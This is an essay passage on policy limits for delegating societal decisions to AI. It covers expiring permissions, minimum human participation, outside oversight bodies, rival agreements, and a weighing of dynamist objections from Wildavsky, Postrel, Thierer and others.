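An expiry date can strengthen or weaken a limit, depending on what expires. If a cap on delegation lapses after five years unless a legislature renews it, a busy or divided legislature will remove the cap by doing nothing. It is safer to let the permission to delegate lapse instead. The tax authority would then have to take its appeals back after five years unless lawmakers agreed to continue, and supporters of more delegation would have to make their case again.

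Expiring permissions work only while people can still do the work when a permission ends. The twelve-unit agency could let every permission lapse after six handovers, but after eleven it would have to renew ten of them. Lawmakers would still vote, but they would have no real alternative to renewal. Renewal should therefore depend on whether staff have recently passed a reversal drill. If they fail, the legislature could allow a short extension for retraining, but repeated extensions would weaken the rule in the same way as repeated handovers.

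### Outside bodies that hold the trigger

A board member defended Anthropic's change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as quoted by Semafor. In the Greek story, Odysseus could not untie himself, and the sailors who could had wax in their ears, so they could not hear the Sirens. Similarly, a trigger is safer when it is controlled by a body that gains nothing from further delegation.

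Auditors under the White House accord can report failures, but the companies choose and hire them. Anthropic's outside trust has a little more power. Since February 2026, it and the board have both had to approve a Risk Report if the company's decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals already pose similar risks. Neither arrangement gives an outside body general authority to stop delegation. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, told reporters in June that governments should be able to block the release of systems that pose unacceptable risks to national security. A body with that power could stop a dangerous model, but it would need separate authority to stop delegation that builds up through many handovers that each look harmless.

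To enforce a limit after human authority has weakened, a body would need its own records and enough people who can judge decisions without AI. It would also need secure funding, courts and officials willing to carry out its orders, and a working substitute for any system it might switch off. It must also keep to limits on what it delegates to AI. Otherwise it could keep all its legal powers while AI systems decided when to use them.

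### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation. If governments also tracked participation across areas of society over time, these minimums would come closer to a running total than any of the existing rules. A country could then see, for example, that people were losing their places in courts, banks and ministries at the same time, even if each institution had lost only a few.

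An office can easily keep the required minimum number of people while their part in the work shrinks. An official who reviews 20 appeals in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. If the office raises the number to 200, every appeal still gets a human signature, but the official has less than two and a half minutes to read it. The minimum should therefore also include time to decide, access to the original evidence, and the ability to choose an option that the AI system did not propose.

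Where skills have already declined, adding more people will not restore control unless they are trained, practice on real cases, and can overrule the system without harming their careers.

### Agreements among rivals

An agreement can remove the penalty for stopping alone. If all 100 firms in the earlier example refrain, each avoids a loss of £4 million. If only 21 refrain, each of them loses £3.95 million from the other 79 handovers, which is still slightly less than the £4 million it would lose if every firm delegated. The firms could sign a contract that takes effect only when enough others have joined, so that no firm has to refrain first.

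Firms outside an agreement would still do better than its members and might take their customers, so the agreement needs wide membership or a penalty for staying out. Anthropic's new commitments are similarly conditional. It promises to match its rivals' safeguards if all the rivals with highly capable models have strong safeguards. But if every company waited for evidence that the others had acted, all could keep their promises without any becoming safer. Someone has to verify what the rivals are doing and start the process.

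Limits on delegating decisions to AI would be particularly hard to verify, because inspectors would have to find out who really makes decisions inside a rival firm or army. Negotiators would also need enough authority at home to carry out what they promised. A minister whose departments could no longer run without AI might sign an agreement to reduce delegation and then be unable to comply.

Schelling points out that "Stop where you are" is a simple demand, while "Go back" raises the question of how far. Rivals who agree early can use their existing arrangements as the limit and inspect them while people still do the work. If they wait until they need to retreat, they will have to agree on which earlier level of delegation to return to and find enough people to take back the work.

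## The objection that gradual change corrects itself

Limits on delegation are expensive to verify and hard to keep, and they would be unnecessary if people corrected excessive delegation as they went along. Many writers on technology think societies usually do. The strength of their arguments depends on whether the trigger for precaution is broad or narrow. A broad trigger would require anyone who hands a decision to AI to show beforehand that the handover is safe. A narrow trigger would exempt most handovers and apply only when a society's capacity to recover nears a minimum or when a single step is drastic enough to cause ruin by itself.

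### The case for leaving gradual delegation alone

The view that restricts precaution to ruin already contains much of this objection. Taleb and colleagues write that "tinkering, bottom-up progress where mistakes are bounded" is how progress has happened, because people can learn from a local failure. They contrast this with an attempt to modernise an air traffic control system by planning everything in advance. The attempt cost 3 to 6 billion dollars, and the planners abandoned it without changing any part of the system, because they could not evaluate the risks of putting it into use. The internet and Wikipedia grew through small changes that people tested. Delegation looks much more like Wikipedia than the air traffic project. A tax office can try an AI system on small fines and keep it if it works, and other offices can learn from the result.

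The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based a theory of safety on learning from mistakes. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky attacked the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against error, which the steam engine could never have met. First models are rarely reliable, and people find their faults by using them, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. Wildavsky also objected to treating future people as present voters, because even one person's preference has infinite value if it extends forever, and would always outweigh the interests of people alive now. Taleb and colleagues based their principle on infinite harm 35 years later.

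Wildavsky called trying to predict and prevent dangers "anticipation", and being able to cope with them once they appear "resilience". According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky in *Risk and Safety*, anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is and what would prevent it without making things worse. Nobody knows how likely a gradual loss of control is, or what would prevent it without making things worse.

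The journalist Virginia Postrel added an argument about who has the knowledge to steer a society. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), she contrasts "dynamists", who favour open-ended trial and error, with people who want to hold society still or direct it from the centre. One of the book's examples is a 1974 petrol rationing plan, under which American officials would have allowed drivers 41, 37 or 33 gallons a month depending on local public transport. An office that decided how many tax appeals each town could give to AI would need the same kind of knowledge.

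In a lecture, Postrel describes the Czechoslovak chemist Otto Wichterle, whose research on soft contact lenses was repeatedly shut down. Wichterle kept working in his kitchen, with an apparatus built partly from a toy construction set, and found a way to mass-produce the lenses. A body that approved only promising projects would probably have rejected his.

Other writers have turned these ideas into rules about the burden of proof. The philosopher Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) requires people who want to restrict a technology to justify the restriction, count the benefits it would prevent, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) proposes "innovation allowed" as the default, with governments addressing any problems later. Thierer accepts exceptions, but wants a cost-benefit analysis in each case. *The Proper Governance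 Default for AI* (2022) applies the argument to AI and cites a history by J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for slowing the learning that would have improved nuclear power and aviation.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to expect time to learn by comparing AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to stay in control, partly because badly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be good business, and they expect a growing share of jobs to consist of supervising AI.

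Kapoor and Narayanan, in later work with Rishi Bommasani, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

### What self-correction requires

Gradual change corrects itself if people can see the errors, the errors stay local, someone can trace them to their cause, and an effective response follows. Contact lenses meet all four conditions. When a new lens hurts, the wearer notices, nobody else is harmed, the cause is obvious, and the wearer can take it out.

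The speed of change affects the first two conditions. Suppose 100 tax offices are adopting the same appeals system, and a hidden fault will cost each office £10 million. If five offices adopt it each year and the fault shows within the first year, the rest can avoid it, and the total loss is £50 million. If the fault takes ten years to show, 50 offices will have the system by then, and the loss is £500 million. If the fault takes ten years to show but 20 offices adopt the system each year, all 100 will have it before anyone discovers the fault, and none can avoid the loss.

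Taleb and colleagues make a similar point about farming. When farmers bred plants selectively, a harmful variety died out in one place before it could spread, but this safeguard works only when change is slow enough. If institutions adopt AI as slowly as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, delegation may be slow enough too. But slow institutions are also slow to reverse a change. A factory owner who had rebuilt around electric motors could not have returned to steam without rebuilding again, and an office that takes ten years to reorganise around AI may need another ten to undo it.

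Dynamists generally prefer liability after an injury to permission beforehand, which works only if someone can trace the harm to its cause. *The Proactionary Principle* praises the common law for holding people liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. A taxpayer whose appeal was wrongly rejected can sue the tax authority. But if a thousand organisations had each contributed a thousandth of a country's loss of control, nobody could win a useful judgment against any one of them.

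Some evidence suggests that responses lag behind use. RAND cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that were expanding their use of AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The survey did not measure whether those companies could do the work without AI, and a company with immature rules may still react well to an obvious failure.

| Error | Visible? | Local? | Traceable? | Response |
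|---|---|---|---|---|
| One office's system rejects valid appeals | Yes, when taxpayers complain | Yes | Yes | Officials decide the appeals again |
| Many offices share a faulty system | Often | No | Usually, to the supplier | Officials take over, if enough remain |
| Officials can no longer recognise a bad decision | Only if someone tests them | At first | Partly | Retraining, while someone can still teach |
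| Society can no longer take its decisions back | Perhaps not | No | No | None, if the loss is permanent |

Most everyday errors resemble the first row. An office that had to prove its system safe before using it would lose the system's benefits and learn less about it than an office that tried it on a few cases. This is a strong argument against a broad trigger.

### When a handover succeeds and still weakens recovery

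The difficult case for the dynamists is a handover with no error to correct. Suppose an AI system decides appeals faster and more accurately than officials did. Complaints and costs fall, and every comparison favours keeping it. Meanwhile the officials get out of practice, and the office stops replacing those who leave. Trial and error selects for good results, and the office's ability to take the work back doesn't affect results until someone needs it.

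Competition can then eliminate the organisations best able to recover. Suppose two firms both rely on AI, but one spends 5% more than the other because it keeps a reserve of trained staff. If each year brings a 2% chance of a failure that only the reserve could handle, there is a 67% chance that no such failure occurs in twenty years. The firm with the reserve has higher costs all that time and may go bankrupt before the reserve is ever needed.

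A long success has hidden a weakness before, in finance. Taleb and colleagues note that the economy had seemed unusually stable from the 1980s until the crash of 2008. Financial firms were becoming more dependent on one another during those years, but people could not tell from the small fluctuations how far a failure would spread. Governments did respond to the crash, which is also evidence for resilience, but they still had officials and central bankers who knew what to do.

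Resilience depends on such people. Wildavsky and Wildavsky write that a resilient society needs large stores of general resources, and list organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. Organisational capacity and knowledge are much of what a society needs to take decisions back. AEI's *Progress and Its Enemies*, a commentary on Postrel, attributes to the economist Friedrich Hayek the related premise that people with direct experience are best placed to adapt to local conditions. When an office hands over its appeals and stops training officials, fewer people have that experience. This kind of delegation therefore reduces the knowledge and experience that trial and error depends on.

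A dynamist could answer that delegation adds to the other resources on the list, because a richer country can afford more retraining and AI systems could do the teaching. This may well be right for many skills, and recovery capacity would then be easier to rebuild than one would expect from counting experienced staff. But the answer can be tested before anyone relies on it, by checking whether newly trained officials can run a service for a month without AI. If they can, the service is above its minimum and a narrow trigger does not apply to it.

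Wildavsky accepted such limits. In *Trial Without Error*, he conceded that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond. He recommended a variety of energy sources so that the country could cope if one failed, and he would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), Wildavsky and Sanford Weiner wrote that if a society were so precarious that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, it would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover.

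Thierer's exceptions fit gradual delegation less well. *Permissionless Innovation* says precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A permanent loss of human control would be irreversible and catastrophic, but it is neither immediate nor tangible, and nobody knows how probable it is. Immediacy is a poor test for a harm that people must prevent long before it arrives. If a country will need a skill in thirty years, but the last officials who can teach it will retire in five, the country must act within those five years.

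More's principle gives immediate threats priority over distant ones and irreversible effects priority over temporary ones, and these priorities conflict here. But under the same principle, a harm should be discounted more when adapting to it is more feasible, so a loss of the ability to adapt would get little or no discount. The need to learn by trial and error is therefore a good reason to reject a broad trigger for precaution, but also a reason to want a narrow one that protects the means of correcting mistakes.

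### Whether people or their AI advisers would notice

Another defence of gradual delegation accepts that successful handovers can weaken people's ability to recover, but relies on them to notice the problem and reverse course. They must see the problem in time, believe it is real, and still be able to act. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all three is about 51%. The students in the trial by Bastani and colleagues did not notice that they had learned less, even though they took an exam in the same session.

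AI advisers could improve these odds. A well-aligned adviser, one that reliably pursues what the people it advises want, could track thousands of handovers across a country, which no firm or ministry does now. It could estimate how many trained people remained and warn ministers when there were too few. If people had such advisers and listened to them, they might avoid the point of no return without any rule.

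Even perfect advice must come early enough to act on. The agency with twelve units of recovery capacity could still make a full return if warned after its sixth handover, but if warned after the eleventh it could only learn what it had lost. Ministers who wanted to be sure they could follow good advice would keep enough capacity to do so, as a narrow trigger requires.

People would also need to know that their advisers were well aligned. Relying on the advisers to warn people when they were using AI too much would be one of the most important handovers. As with audits that rely on AI, people could check the advisers only if they kept some skill of their own.

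A defender of the advisers might say that a good adviser could see that the minimum was wasteful and recommend abolishing it. But people could wait to follow that advice until they had strong grounds for trusting it. If they abolished the minimum first and then found that their trust was misplaced, they would find it harder to restore the trained staff and independent records.

This objection defeats either kind of trigger only if people can reliably notice the change in time and reverse it, and whether they can is unknown. It defeats a narrow trigger only if keeping the minimum is also burdensome enough to justify giving up the protection it provides.

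### Whether precaution could bring a slow ruin of its own

Caution also harms people, though its victims are harder to see. Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue that richer societies are generally healthier, and quote Peter Huber's estimate that, for a 45-year-old factory worker, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every workplace hazard. An essay in Communications of the ACM argues that a precautionary approach to AI could deprive people of life-saving benefits.

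Small losses of growth add up, as small handovers do. If a broad trigger reduced annual growth from 2% to 1.5%, people would be about 39% poorer after a century than without it. That would not be ruin in the strict sense, because growth could speed up again once the rule was gone, but the slowdown could still make ruin more likely. If other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% chance of ruin each year and AI could halve it, delaying AI by ten years would add about half a percentage point to the total chance of ruin. The delay would be justified on these grounds only if it reduced the chance of ruin from AI by more than that.

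Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids every option therefore also applies to precaution against ruin. Thierer quotes Sunstein's remark that it makes no sense to avert one catastrophe by taking steps that create other catastrophic risks. A broad trigger cannot meet its own standard, because nobody could show with near-certainty that slowing AI throughout the economy would be safe. Defenders of a narrow trigger cannot show this either, so they have to give up the claim that their rule overrides everything else and compare how it and the alternatives affect the chance of ruin.

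The people who enforce precaution could also become a danger. Wildavsky warned that guarding against every conceivable risk raises costs until small organisations cannot compete, which concentrates risk in a few large ones whose mistakes are more likely to be catastrophic. A body that approved every handover would learn how every firm worked and could favour its allies. If a country made a million handovers a year and each took two days to review, the body would need about 9,000 full-time reviewers. Officials would be tempted to let AI do the reviewing, which would itself be the kind of excessive delegation the rule was meant to prevent.

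Enforcing a narrow trigger takes much less power. Different bodies could run drills in hospitals, courts and tax offices, and none would need to see a firm's plans or approve its software. A body that could stop handovers below the minimum could still abuse that power, so courts would need to be able to overrule it.

R Street's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a 2023 study by Thierer, argues that a worldwide AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work, because no major power will restrict itself while its rivals advance. This is a serious problem for a broad trigger, which would put a country at a great disadvantage if others did not adopt it. It is a smaller problem for trained reserves, since a country benefits from being able to keep its services running when its AI systems fail, whatever its rivals do. Armies are the hardest exception because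 they compete on speed. The danger of slow ruin through precaution thus rules out a broad trigger, but would rule out a narrow one only if the minimum proved very expensive or its enforcers very powerful. A few ministries could try the minimum to find out how expensive it is.

### Whether the danger is too speculative to pay for

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues for addressing more urgent harms first because resources are limited. Wildavsky and Weiner raised the general problem that a society would exhaust itself trying to prevent every evil people can imagine, since these are unlimited and only a limited number of evils happen.

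Confident forecasts of permanent decline have also been wrong. Postrel (1997), in *Resilience vs. Anticipation*, recalls a 1988 *Harvard Business Review* article by Charles Ferguson of MIT. Ferguson reported that most experts expected American microelectronics to fall into "permanent, decisive inferiority" within ten years unless industry and government changed deeply. Postrel points out that Ferguson and the experts had not foreseen an industry driven by microprocessors, software and networks. One failed forecast proves little about another, but this one shows that experts can mistake a change in what matters for an irreversible loss.

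The reply is that a possible permanent loss can justify spending even when it is unlikely. A May lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) argues that extinction differs from other economic shocks because it destroys all future welfare, and that institutions are likely to spend too little on preventing it, partly because much of the benefit goes to later generations and other countries. The argument is weaker for a loss of control that left people alive and comfortable, so a calculation should not assume that everything of value would disappear.

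Suppose that a country values its whole future at fifty years of national income, and that a permanent loss of control would destroy half of that. A narrow trigger that costs 0.1% of national income a year pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of that loss by more than

0.001 / 25 = 0.00004,

or one in 25,000. A broad trigger that costs 5% of national income would have to reduce the chance by more than one in 500 a year. It therefore needs fifty times as large a reduction in risk, and nobody has evidence of one that size.

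The invented figures favour the narrow trigger partly because they assume it costs little. If it actually reduces the risk by one in a million a year, the objection holds against the narrow trigger too, even at the assumed cost. Researchers have measured some loss of skill among people who use AI, but nobody has measured how often such losses lead to a permanent loss of control over a society, or how much a minimum level of recovery capacity would reduce that chance.

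Some of the spending would be worthwhile even if the scenario never happened. Officials who can work without AI are useful during a cyberattack or when a supplier goes bankrupt, and drills can reveal ordinary faults. Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience even though they regard AI as a normal technology. A sceptic could reasonably pay for drills and some trained reserves while refusing, for now, to let a poor result block the next handover.
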